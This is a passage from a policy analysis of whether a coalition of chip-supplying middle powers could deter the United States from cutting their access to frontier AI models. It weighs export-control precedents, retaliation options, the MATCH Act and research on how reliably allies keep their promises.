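In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea: EUV photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (used to clean and etch chips) and a plastic film for displays. Japan cited security concerns, but South Korea treated the controls as retaliation for its courts ordering Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers. Samsung and SK hynix relied heavily on Japan for these materials, but neither reported stopping production. They used their stocks and looked for other suppliers, and Japan approved a first shipment of photoresist after about five weeks.

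South Korea conceded nothing for more than three years. In March 2023 a new president, Yoon Suk Yeol, who wanted better relations with Tokyo anyway, proposed that a Korean foundation pay the labourers, and Japan lifted the controls that month. By then South Korea had been developing its own suppliers (Liu 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). Korean firms made real progress with hydrogen fluoride, and Japanese producers lost business they had held for years. Korean firms made much less progress with EUV resist, where three Japanese companies still have about nine-tenths of the world market. Ward-Jackson's comparison with a bee sting therefore fits some inputs better than others, and a supplier may keep its market after a cutoff if its product is hard enough to make.

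The Japanese case is a weak test of a full cutoff, because Japan never stopped exports altogether. It does suggest that a licensing scheme with frequent approvals prompts the target to look for alternatives without hurting it enough to make it yield.

China went much further on 4 April 2025, when it began to require export licences for seven rare-earth elements and the magnets that contain them, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, which manufacturers put in products from car seats to missiles. It approved licences so slowly that by May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. In May, less than two months after the controls began, Ford ran out of magnets and closed a factory in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki paused production of a small car in Japan.

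The concessions came quickly too. In May Washington had imposed its own restrictions on exports to China, including chip-design software, and in June it agreed to drop several of them in return for faster rare-earth licences. In October China announced far broader controls, and three weeks later Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year but kept the April ones. The United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it, and cut a tariff linked to the drug fentanyl from 20% to 10%. China also promised to act against fentanyl and buy American soybeans, so the American concessions are difficult to credit to the magnets alone. Even so, Washington changed export controls that it had usually said were not negotiable.

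Unlike EUV machines, HBM and photoresist resemble magnets in the ways that made the Chinese controls work. Manufacturers use them continuously, keep small stocks and have few alternative suppliers. But the magnet shortage forced working car plants to close and send workers home, whereas an HBM shortage would mostly delay data centres that haven't been built yet. Most voters wouldn't notice for some time, and people who oppose data centres in their area might welcome the delay.

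Investors would notice at once. When Trump answered China's new controls on 10 October 2025 by threatening an extra 100% tariff, the S&P 500 index of American shares fell by 2.7%. The tariff threat probably caused more of that fall than the controls did. But the value of Nvidia and the large AI companies depends heavily on expected growth, which an HBM cutoff would stop, so their shares would likely fall on the day it was announced. An administration that watches the stock market would come under pressure months before any data centre ran short of memory. The effect depends on investors believing that the cutoff will last. If they expect the coalition to give in after a week, prices will soon recover.

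### What the members would lose

The coalition would lose sales as soon as it stopped exporting, while the target could still draw on its stocks. The investment bank Bernstein estimated HBM sales in the third quarter of 2026 at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. At that rate, the two companies would sell about $65 billion a year, most of it to American companies and their suppliers.

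South Korea could bear this better than the total suggests. By Bernstein's estimate, HBM brought in only about a tenth of SK hynix's revenue that quarter, which was about $75 billion with an operating margin of 80%. The rest came mostly from ordinary memory, whose price has risen enormously. SK hynix can also convert HBM lines to ordinary memory. It did this with some of its capacity when HBM4 fell behind schedule, making memory for servers and mobile devices instead, and in the present shortage it would have little trouble selling more. It might permanently lose only a small part of the $7.6 billion.

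That holds only while the dispute stays limited to HBM. The American cloud companies short of HBM would also be buying a lot of ordinary server memory from the same two firms. South Korea could threaten to withhold that too. Losing both would hurt the United States much more, since AI servers need both kinds and Micron has only about a quarter of the market. But South Korea would then be risking its most profitable business, rather than just a tenth of it.

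The cost to the Netherlands depends on which factories the cutoff covers. Refusing machines to factories on American soil would cost ASML little, because other buyers would take them. ASML doesn't expect to meet demand in 2027 or 2028, and some customers have already asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. Such a refusal would also achieve little, for the geographic reasons given above. Refusing customers in Taiwan would be serious, because they provided 25.5% of ASML's sales in 2025, or about €8.3 billion. Customers in South Korea provided another 25%. Sim and colleagues think that losing a key market would probably bring the company down. That seems too pessimistic for an interruption of a few months, given that ASML had a record quarter ending in September. It is more plausible for a cutoff lasting years, because ASML develops each generation of machines with a handful of leading customers,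 two of which provided 38% of its sales in 2025.

Japan would lose the least money, because photoresist is cheap compared with the chips it helps to make. This also makes withholding it attractive, since a small loss for the supplier can stop a factory worth tens of billions. However, most of those factories belong to Taiwan and South Korea, so Japan's partners would lose more than Japan would.

### If AI progress speeds up

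A cutoff that takes two years to hurt is a weak threat if the contest over AI is settled within a year. Some proponents of a pledge, including Davidson, expect AI to improve very quickly once it does much of its own research. If the US government expects this too, the prospect of an EUV machine shortage in 2028 will do little to deter it from cutting access in 2027.

Faster growth in computing power helps the coalition to some extent if it withholds HBM. If computing power doubles every year, an HBM cutoff leaves the United States 16% short after six months. If it doubles every five months, the shortfall by then is 34%, because the United States has missed more growth. An EUV cutoff that takes a year to have an effect does no harm in those six months, however fast computing power grows.

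But the percentage of total computing power lost may be the wrong measure of how much a cutoff would hurt. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. If they double what each chip can do every year, then a year after an HBM cutoff the United States would have 2.4 times its original capacity instead of 4 times. That is 41% less than it would have had, but still rapid progress. If the government thought that one training run would decide the contest, it could also reassign chips from chatbots and video generators to that project. The shortage might then barely affect the project and would instead fall on customers and shareholders.

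An HBM cutoff aimed at American companies would still let Chinese companies add computing power as fast as their own factories allow. The best Chinese open-weight model is only months behind, so the United States could lose its lead if its computing power barely grew for a year. An American president may fear this more than any other consequence of a cutoff, and it would take less than two years to appear. Japan, Taiwan and South Korea also have strong reasons of their own to avoid it.

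## Could the United States hit back harder or split the coalition?

The United States could retaliate against a supply cutoff, and the coalition would have to judge beforehand whether it could withstand that. A country has escalation dominance when it can answer each step in a conflict with one that hurts the other side more. The United States has it over any single middle power and probably over most groups of them, though its strongest responses have little to do with chips.

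The prospect of retaliation weakens a pledge even if the United States never retaliates. Suppose the members value restored access at 30 units and think a cutoff has a 50% chance of restoring it. Their expected gain is 15, which exceeds the 5 units of sales they would lose. If they also expect 12 units of harm from retaliation, their total expected loss rises to 17 and the cutoff is no longer worth starting. Washington can make the same calculation and will then put q, the chance that the cutoff happens, close to zero, so even a large H won't make the pledge effective. But retaliation would also hurt the United States, so the members may doubt that it would follow. In this example, the cutoff remains worthwhile as long as they put the chance of retaliation below 83%.

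### Retaliation inside the chip industry

American export law reaches goods made abroad in two main ways. A foreign product can need an American licence if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. The foreign direct product rule covers foreign goods made with American technology or software, even if they contain no American parts, and the Commerce Department chooses which goods, buyers and destinations it applies to. Nearly every advanced chip is made with some American tool or software, so the department can apply the rule to most of the industry. A company that ignores it risks prosecution and the loss of its American suppliers.

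Because the rule can only forbid sales, not force them, it is a strong answer to Davidson's plan to sell chips and machines to China. Washington already uses it to stop South Korean HBM from reaching China. The rule is a weaker answer to a country that just refuses to ship, since Washington could only punish that country by blocking its other sales. For the Netherlands, those would be ASML's sales to China, which the company expects to make up about 20% of its total sales this year (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

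Washington has a more drastic option because ASML relies on American parts. Dylan, a Harvard scholar who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, lists these parts in *Challenges to Chokepoints*. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, makes the light source for EUV machines, and another subsidiary in San Jose develops tools that find defects at the scale those machines print. ASML also builds the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, but the parts probably matter more today, because the licence goes back to research from the 1990s and patents normally last twenty years.

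If Washington stopped Cymer's exports, ASML could not finish any new EUV machines. This would cost the Netherlands far more than refusing its American customers, who take only a small share of ASML's machines. But TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix would also get no new EUV machines, and Nvidia depends on all three, so Washington would cause much of the disruption that the coalition was threatening.

South Korea is more exposed to a ban on chip design software, which comes mainly from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence and from a German-owned business based in Oregon. Samsung and SK hynix need this software to design each new generation of memory. They could keep making chips they have already designed, so a ban would hurt them gradually, by delaying new products. Both firms also make a large share of their memory, though not their HBM, in Chinese factories that use American equipment. They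 have already limited upgrades there under American pressure, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. At the end of 2025 Washington replaced their standing permission to bring in equipment with one-year licences, so it could now do them serious damage by not renewing them. That would also hurt American companies that are short of memory.

### Retaliation elsewhere

Measures outside the chip industry are more believable because they would do less harm to American AI companies, and tariffs are the most likely. The United States bought about half of South Korea's car exports in 2024 and about a third of Japan's, and a tariff on cars would not slow data centres. Canada is even more exposed because it sells most of its exports to the United States, but it controls none of the inputs that would make a cutoff hurt. The Netherlands sells comparatively little to the United States.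 Washington can also single out individual EU members, as President Trump did in January 2026 when he threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including the Netherlands, over Greenland. He dropped the threat within days.

Financial pressure would hurt South Korea most. In a crisis the Federal Reserve lends dollars to the central banks of Canada, Britain, Japan, Switzerland and the eurozone through permanent swap lines. South Korea asked for a swap line during its tariff talks in 2025 but did not get one, so investors would have more reason to worry about its currency in a long dispute with Washington. Full banking sanctions on an ally seem very unlikely.

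European members would be more vulnerable to a loss of cloud services, because their governments and companies rely heavily on Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in The Hague, lost his Microsoft email account after Washington put him under sanctions, the Associated Press reported. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. Cutting off a whole country would be far more damaging, but it would persuade other governments to leave American cloud providers, so Washington would more likely target a ministry or a few officials.

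American military protection would be the hardest loss to replace. South Korea faces a nuclear-armed neighbour and has no nuclear weapons of its own. Japan relies on the United States against China, and European governments rely on it against Russia. Merely announcing a review of American troop numbers would alarm Seoul. Withdrawing troops would hurt Washington's own interests, because it wants its bases in Japan and South Korea for its rivalry with China. But a South Korean government would hesitate to rely on that to deter a withdrawal when all it stood to gain was access to a chatbot, or even a very good cyberdefence model.

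### The Dutch talks of 2022 to 2024

There is little direct evidence of how American officials weigh an ally's chokepoint. Dylan collected some by interviewing senior former officials from both sides of a negotiation in which Washington pressed the Netherlands to restrict exports of deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines to China. These machines are an older and less precise type than EUV. Dylan does not state the number of interviewees.

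In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' exports of chipmaking equipment to China, then urged its allies to do the same. President Biden raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in January 2023, and the two governments reached an unpublished deal that month. The Dutch introduced a licence requirement for the most advanced DUV machines in June. They then granted ASML licences to keep shipping until January 2024, and it reportedly sent 21 machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

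In October 2023 Washington also claimed control over some older models by setting the permitted share of American content at zero. It complained when it learned of the large shipments, and the Dutch revoked licences for two of the newest models in January 2024. In September 2024 the Netherlands put the older models under its own controls, and Washington's direct claim over them lapsed.

Dylan doubts that the Dutch did as well as they seemed to. They kept lucrative sales going for months, and the United States restricted its own firms first, which Alan Estevez, a senior commerce official, publicly called a "down payment". But Washington would not have imposed those controls unless it had expected them to slow China anyway, and the two sides had agreed the gradual timetable in advance.

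Many of the former American officials wished they had moved faster. They could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start, and one described it as a "pistol on the table". They held back partly because they feared that allies would design American parts out of their products, but mainly because Biden had promised to repair alliances. None of the officials cited the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for the delay.

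This is evidence against the idea that owning a chokepoint brings influence by itself, but it is much weaker evidence about a pledge. The Dutch were defending their right to sell to China and did not threaten to withhold anything from the United States, so American officials had no explicit threat to fear. The study also covers only one country and one set of talks, with no coalition, and Dylan presents it as a preview of a longer paper. Retired officials may prefer to remember acting out of loyalty to allies rather than caution. But if loyalty did restrain them, the Dutch have less protection now, because the Trump administration has been more willing to pressure its allies.

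Dylan concludes that a middle power needs to meet three conditions to have meaningful leverage:

1. It controls a chokepoint that the leading power cannot easily replace.
2. Losing the input would cost the leading power more than it costs the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand escalation, in the same industry or in others, for long enough to matter.

ASML meets the first condition but probably not the second, since Washington could stop its whole EUV business. South Korea does better on the second, because American data centres can't grow without HBM and its own losses would be fairly small. It struggles with the third, because Washington could use car imports, access to dollars and troop deployments to make Seoul's losses much larger than the lost HBM sales.

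A coalition meets the first condition more fully than its members do alone, but it doesn't automatically meet the third. Washington can concentrate its retaliation on one country, and the others can't easily share that country's tariffs or military risk.

### How Washington could split the members

The United States could split the coalition by offering one important member better terms. The cutoff would then be weaker but cost the remaining members just as much, so each would have more reason to seek its own deal before the others did. Washington is used to bargaining this way. In 2025, it settled tariff disputes with Japan, South Korea and the EU separately.

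Restored AI access would be the easiest thing for Washington to offer individual coalition members. It could license a model for South Korea, giving up almost nothing, and still refuse the Netherlands. Officials rejected Britain's request for an exemption in June, but they then restored access for named American organisations before everyone else. The same method would work with a list of countries. Washington has already treated these countries differently in its export controls on chipmaking equipment. When it extended the foreign direct product rule in December 2024, it exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not equipment from South Korea.

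Pax Silica gives Washington another way to reward members separately. Its founding declaration of December 2025 is not binding, and the Elcano Royal Institute describes it mainly as a political signal. But the institute also sees it as dividing allies, who help build the American AI supply chain, from clients, who only buy from it. Allies would have priority in a disruption. The institute also finds that Washington prefers to deal with European countries individually, above all the Netherlands, because a fragmented Europe is easier to manage.

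The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026, during the access cut. That same month, Dutch ministers were in Washington for the second time in a short period to discuss the MATCH Act, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The country with the best-known chokepoint in the AI supply chain therefore chose closer ties with the United States even though it had lost access to Fable and faced new limits on ASML, its largest technology company. It got little visible reward. In July, American lawmakers moved to put the MATCH Act and two other export control measures into the annual defence bill, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

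Washington can also offer inducements. A programme announced in July 2025 promotes exports of the whole American AI "stack", from data centre hardware to applications, to keep countries from turning to China (GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) calls the programme largely overlooked). A government worried about losing access might well accept such a package in return for staying out of a pledge, which would make it more dependent on the United States.

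On 14 August, Reuters reported on a blunter threat in a draft State Department letter (Martina, 2026, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*). The letter was addressed to the 35 countries that had signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. Any that also joined the rival organisation Xi Jinping launched in July would be excluded from the American-led coalition. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft read. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both.

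Even if Washington sent the letter, the threat would be fairly mild, because an excluded country would mostly lose shared investment opportunities. The threat matters more as a sign that Washington would respond to a rival grouping of middle powers by making each government choose for itself. Members also could not safely turn to China instead. Martina reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models.

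### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would give American allies 150 days to adopt controls like those of the United States on chipmaking equipment for China. If they didn't, Washington would impose its own through the foreign direct product rule (Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*). The main targets are ASML and Japan's Nikon and Canon (CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*), and the restrictions would also affect Tokyo Electron. A report in October estimated that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk (IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026)).

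The bill had not become law by early December. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). But *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, has since said the proposal is too broad and may have to wait until next year.

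One change to the bill during the negotiations could help Washington divide its allies. The original version set a presumption that officials would refuse licences for servicing and spare parts as well as for new machines (Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*). Under the softened version that Faisal describes, ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission. This is better for ASML than a ban, but the US government could grant permission to one ally's companies and deny it to another's. The Dutch government would have to consider those permissions before signing a pledge.

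### What might hold Washington back

Washington also depends on these countries, above all in its contest with China. The United States can't keep advanced chipmaking machines from China on its own, because it doesn't make all of them. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the Office of Rep. Baumgartner, Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican sponsor of the MATCH Act, complains that American restrictions are stricter than those of close allies, which "puts American companies last".

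Washington's controls on China also depend on allied engineers. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts think the tools in China's most advanced factories would all stop working within a year without staff from ASML and Tokyo Electron. Washington can order the engineers out through the foreign direct product rule, but it relies on allied companies and customs officers to enforce the order. The Dutch shipments of late 2023 show how much can get through when an ally's enforcement is half-hearted. An ally angry about American retaliation could quietly enforce the controls just as loosely, which Washington would find harder to punish than an open embargo.

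The same dependence on engineers gives the coalition a way to escalate. If a limited cutoff of HBM led to harsh retaliation, the Dutch and Japanese could stop servicing machines in American factories. If the estimate for China is even roughly right for the United States, Intel and Micron would lose existing production within a year, as well as the chance to expand. This would still hurt the coalition's members, and Washington could retaliate again with tariffs or security measures. But an American president couldn't assume that the first retaliation would end the dispute.

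A group may also withstand pressure that would overwhelm one member, and the dispute over the MATCH Act is an early test of this. In November the Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and said the cabinet was working closely with Brussels. By the start of December the European Commission and major EU states had backed the Dutch, and Brussels was preparing for a possible trade confrontation, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026).

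This is more support than the Dutch seem to have used in 2023, when they negotiated with Washington largely on their own. It is too early to tell whether the support has made a difference. Lawmakers softened the rules on servicing and may yet delay the bill, but companies were also lobbying, and Gallego had his own objections. Other EU members can also back this cause more easily than a supply cutoff, because the EU is defending a European company's right to sell and they lose nothing unless Washington retaliates. Under a pledge, they would risk the same retaliation to support ASML in refusing sales.

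## Do allies keep costly promises, and do promises drag them into conflicts?

Other EU members have lost little so far by supporting the Dutch over the MATCH Act. Members of a supply pledge would have to accept real losses, sometimes for another country's sake. Governments have long made similar promises in military alliances, and political scientists have counted how often governments kept them once a war began. Their estimates range from about one time in seven to three times in four, depending mostly on which promises they include and what they count as keeping one.

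### The record in war

Researchers start from a list of wars, look up which other states had treaties with the countries fighting, and check what those allies did. One of the first counts, published by Alan Sabrosky in 1980, covered 1816 to 1965 and found that allies joined the fighting in 27% of cases. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) reports that another early count, by Randolph Siverson and Joel King, found 23%. Both low figures measure how often allies fought rather than how often they kept their promises, and many of those allies had promised only to consult or to stay neutral.

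Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, read the treaties and counted a case only if the war met the treaty's terms. They found that before 1945 allies did what they had promised 74.5% of the time. This is a fairer measure of whether allies keep their promises, but it is too favorable a guide to a supply pledge. It includes promises of neutrality, which an ally can keep by doing nothing, whereas members of a supply pledge would have to act.

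Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann (2018) used similar rules but extended the count to 2003. Allies kept their promises half the time overall, and 41% of the time when they had promised to defend each other. Storm counts 59 tests of defence pacts in their data before 1945 and 43 from 1945 on. Those totals imply that allies kept 36 promises (61%) in the earlier period but only six (14%) in the later one.

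A fall that steep suggests a problem with the measure, and some of the cases are odd. In the Football War of 1969, El Salvador fought Honduras. Both belonged to the same regional defence treaties, so the other members could not have defended one without fighting the other, yet the dataset records the treaties as broken. It also records the pact between Australia, New Zealand and the United States as broken in the Korean War, because an early version of the war data left out New Zealand's troops. It records the Arab League's defence treaty as broken in seven different wars.

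The New Zealand error shows how strict the test is for groups. The whole pact counted as a failure because one member was absent, even though the other two fought.

The rules also exclude help short of fighting. To count as having joined a war, an ally must send at least 1,000 troops or lose at least 100 in battle. In August 1958 China began shelling islands held by Taiwan, an American ally. The United States sent artillery and air-to-air missiles, escorted supply ships and drew up plans for nuclear strikes. China declared a ceasefire in October, and Taiwan kept the islands. The dataset lists this as an American violation, even though Taiwan got most of what an ally could want.

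In the newest count, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds's *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025), the results are less pessimistic. They estimate that allies fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that wars invoked over two centuries. They too find lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances of several countries, but trace the low figure for such alliances to a small number of closely related cases.

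These rates can serve as estimates of q, the chance that the coalition carries out its threat. In the earlier example, cutting access is worth 10 units to Washington, so the expected harm from a supply cutoff must exceed 10 to deter it. A complete cutoff does 50 units of harm, or 15 if American firms hold large stocks.

| Record used for q | Promises kept | Expected harm, complete cutoff | Expected harm, large stocks |
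|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues, all types of promise before 1945 | 74.5% | 37 | 11 |
| Chiba and colleagues, two centuries | about 67% | 33 | 10 |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts, 1816–2003 | 41% | 21 | 6 |
| Sabrosky, all alliances, 1816–1965 | 27% | 14 | 4 |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts, 1945–2003 | 14% | 7 | 2 |

Even a mediocre record of keeping promises is enough to deter if the cutoff would be severe, but if American firms have stocked up, the coalition needs a record as good as the highest estimate in this table. Officials in Washington would not take q from a dataset, but if they expected middle powers to behave like average allies, their own estimate would fall within the table's range.

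### Why weak alliances get tested

War records are a poor guide to how well alliances deter, because aggressors choose whom to attack. In Alastair Smith's 1995 model, a state considering war takes into account whether its target's allies will fight. It tends to leave reliable alliances alone and attack where it expects the allies to stay out, so reliable alliances rarely appear in war records.

The effect can be large. Suppose that 80 of 100 alliances are firm, with a 90% chance that the allies would fight, and 20 are shaky, with a 20% chance. On average, the allies would fight 76% of the time. If aggressors attack members of only four firm alliances but ten shaky ones, the allies would be expected to fight in 3.6 of the firm cases and two of the shaky ones, or 5.6 of 14. A researcher who studied only these wars would report a reliability of 40% rather than 76%.

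Real wars have tested a small and unusual set of alliances. Storm finds that 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945 faced a test by these rules, but only 19% of those active between 1945 and 2003. NATO isn't among the 19%. Its members have invoked their mutual defence clause once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the dataset excludes that case because the attackers weren't a state.

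But an alliance may also go untested because nobody wanted to attack its members in the first place. Nieman and Gibler make this argument about democracies, which have a good reputation as allies. They think that democracies tend to live in peaceful surroundings, where allies seldom call on them and they have few chances to break a promise. Most likely members of a supply pledge are democracies, so this is a reason not to put too much weight on their reputation. (South Korea, with North Korea next door, hardly fits the description.)

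Selection also requires an aggressor that considers the alliance before acting. If Leicht is right that the officials behind the June order barely considered allies, Washington could accidentally trigger a firm pledge as easily as a shaky one. The members' reliability could not have deterred Washington in that case, and they would have to decide whether to carry out a threat that had already failed.

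### After the threat has failed

Members would pledge a joint supply cutoff to prevent Washington from cutting their access to frontier AI. If Washington orders the cut anyway, carrying out the pledge will cost them money. Their remaining reasons to go ahead are that the cutoff might get access restored and that breaking a public promise would also hurt them.

Let V be the value to the members of restored access, p the chance that a supply cutoff restores it, c the cost of the cutoff including expected retaliation, and r the cost of backing down. Going ahead gives them pV − c, and backing down gives them −r. They should therefore carry out the threat when

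p × V + r > c.

In the earlier retaliation example, the members expected to gain 15 and lose 17 by going ahead, so they back down if there is no penalty for doing so. If the penalty is more than 2, they go ahead.

The same difficulty arises with nuclear threats, which could be suicidal to carry out. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed in the 1950s that a government could make such threats believable by leaving itself no way out, as Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon compared two remedies, which he called sinking costs and tying hands. A government sinks costs by paying something in advance that it will not get back. It ties its hands by arranging to suffer later if it backs down.

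For an export ban, sinking costs might mean that Seoul pays Samsung and SK hynix to prepare some HBM lines for making other memory. That money is spent whether or not the United States cuts access, so it doesn't raise r. But it is evidence that Seoul means to keep its promise, because a government that expected to give in would have little reason to spend it. The preparations may also lower the cost of the ban. If they reduced lost sales from 5 units to 2, the total cost would fall from 17 to 14, and the members would go ahead even if backing down carried no penalty.

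Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, analyses a military version of this double effect, in which mobilising an army costs money at once and also improves the chance of winning a war. He shows that states can then bluff, so Washington could not treat the members' costly preparations as proof that they meant to use them.

A government could tie its hands with a law that automatically stops export licences if the country loses access to frontier AI. Ministers would then need parliament's approval to resume shipments. Fearon concluded that leaders should generally prefer tying their hands, when they can, to sinking costs (spending money in advance), even though tying their hands makes a fight more likely. Reiter doubts that they do. He argues that governments prefer to spend the money and nearly always keep a way out of a war, because being stuck in the wrong one would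 be so terrible. He limits this argument to war. An export ban is easier to reverse, so governments might accept tighter rules for export bans than for sending troops, but ministers rarely like giving up their discretion over anything important.

The size of r is uncertain. *Previous commitments & future promises* cites a 2008 finding by Douglas Gibler that leaders who had violated earlier agreements were less likely to form new alliances. Voters may care too. Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* reports a survey experiment in six countries, including the United States, Britain and India, in which formal alliances influenced people's support for sending troops to help a country under attack. But people might feel less strongly about a promise to withhold memory chips.

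Other members might even welcome a broken promise. Henry argues in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* that when the United States abandons one ally, the others don't necessarily lose faith in it, and that allies who fear escalation more than abandonment will encourage it to back down. Under a supply pledge, Tokyo might publicly urge The Hague to stand firm but be privately relieved when it didn't. In that case r would be close to zero, because no member would hold a broken pledge against another.

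### Abandonment and entrapment

In 1984, Glenn Snyder described two risks that members of an alliance face: abandonment, when an ally fails to help when it should, and entrapment, when an ally pulls a member into a conflict over interests the member doesn't share. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A state that commits itself firmly is less likely to lose its ally, but the ally may take more risks because it expects support. Staying vague keeps the state out of its ally's quarrels but gives the ally a reason to seek other partners.

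The Netherlands would face both risks under a supply pledge. South Korea might keep selling HBM to American companies after Dutch users lost access to those companies' models, or it might start a dispute with Washington that required the Dutch to stop exporting ASML's machines. An automatic pledge protects the Dutch against being left alone but exposes them to South Korea's disputes. Letting each government decide when the time comes reduces that exposure, but the Dutch can then count on less help.

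In 1990, Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder described an extreme form of entrapment. In their account of 1914, Germany followed Austria-Hungary into war, and France followed Russia, because each relied on its ally for its own security. They called this chain-ganging, after prisoners shackled together who must all follow if one runs off a cliff. They argued that it happens when several great powers face each other and leaders believe that attackers have the advantage, so that an ally might fall before help arrives. When leaders believe that defence is easier, they wait and leave the fighting to others, which Christensen and Snyder called buck-passing. Britain and France did this in the 1930s.

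Later researchers found few clear cases of entrapment. Tongfi Kim argued in 2011 that states foresee the danger when they write a treaty, so they limit when they must help. Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, reviewed American conflicts since the Second World War and found only five in which an alliance might have drawn the United States in: two crises over Taiwan, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. He thinks the United States acted largely for its own reasons even in those. He added in War on the Rocks that most allies help keep American troops at home.

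Beckley's evidence is about the United States, the strongest member of every alliance he studied. It can refuse an ally with little fear of losing it, but a smaller country may feel it has to follow a stronger ally into a conflict. Still, smaller allies also seem to be good at staying out of conflicts. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article review 112 on divided priorities* discusses research on the Vietnam War, which finds that allies often oppose their protector's interventions and offer little substantial support. They worry that a long war will leave the protector unable to defend them.

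Escape clauses are a large part of the explanation. In their 1954 treaty, the United States and Taiwan each agreed that, after an attack, it would "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". The treaty doesn't specify what action, how much or how soon. Washington joined the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization on the condition that it would have to respond only to communist aggression, so the treaty did not oblige it to help Pakistan, a fellow member, when India attacked in 1971. Reiter's *The Flexibility of America's Cold War Alliances* (2025) describes how Washington repeatedly used such wording to stay out of conflicts, with President Johnson's decision to intervene in Vietnam as the one exception.

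Vague wording also explains why Reiter finds no clear violation of any alliance treaty since 1945 while Berkemeier and Fuhrmann find dozens. They treat a promise to "act" as a promise to fight, and he doesn't. On either reading, a supply pledge with similar wording would be unreliable. If allies seldom end up in each other's wars because their treaties let them stay out, such a pledge would be unlikely to drag members into disputes, but they could also easily ignore it. Leppo, in *Crafting Commitment*, studies how states use precise wording and joint institutions to manage the fears of being abandoned and of being dragged into a conflict. No wording can remove both fears, because a clause that lets South Korea stay out of a reckless Dutch dispute also lets it stay out of a justified one.

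### When one member's dispute triggers the pledge

Suppose the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea have promised to stop exporting chipmaking machines and HBM to American customers within thirty days if Washington denies frontier models to users in any of the four countries. Congress then passes the MATCH Act, and the Dutch government refuses to make ASML stop servicing certain machines in China. Washington orders American providers to deny their frontier models to Dutch users until the Dutch government complies. German, Japanese and South Korean users keep their access.

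The order plainly meets the trigger, so all four governments are obliged to cut off supply. But South Korea has lost nothing yet. It would benefit from restoring Dutch access mainly by preserving the pledge for its own future use. If that is worth 4 units to South Korea and a cutoff has a 50% chance of success, its expected gain is 2. If it would again lose 17 units by carrying out the cutoff, it will go ahead only if it would lose more than 15 by backing down. That threshold was only 2 when the members had lost access themselves.

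South Korea would also have a commercial reason not to help the Dutch, because ASML's Chinese customers include CXMT, a memory maker that competes with Samsung and SK hynix. Seoul would be giving up HBM sales and risking American tariffs on its cars partly so that Dutch engineers could keep maintaining machines in a competitor's factory. Japan has more reason to sympathize with the Dutch, because the MATCH Act would also restrict Tokyo Electron, and Germany has a direct interest in ASML through its suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf. Both would find it easier to help than South Korea would, but withholding HBM would hurt the United States sooner than any other part of the cutoff.

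Washington could also give Seoul a reason to stay out by replacing the one-year licences for Samsung's and SK hynix's factories in China with longer ones. Washington would give up little by doing this. South Korean ministers could then argue that the Dutch had brought the order on themselves, ask for consultations, and let the thirty days run out.

This would be abandonment, which seems much more likely than entrapment. Fear of entrapment would still cause problems, mostly before anyone signed. South Korean negotiators would foresee such a case and insist on a way out, such as an exception that freed them from helping a member that had provoked the cut. Washington would then claim provocation every time. Without an exception, the Dutch might take a harder line over ASML because they could count on South Korea to withhold memory chips. Snyder warned about this kind of recklessness.

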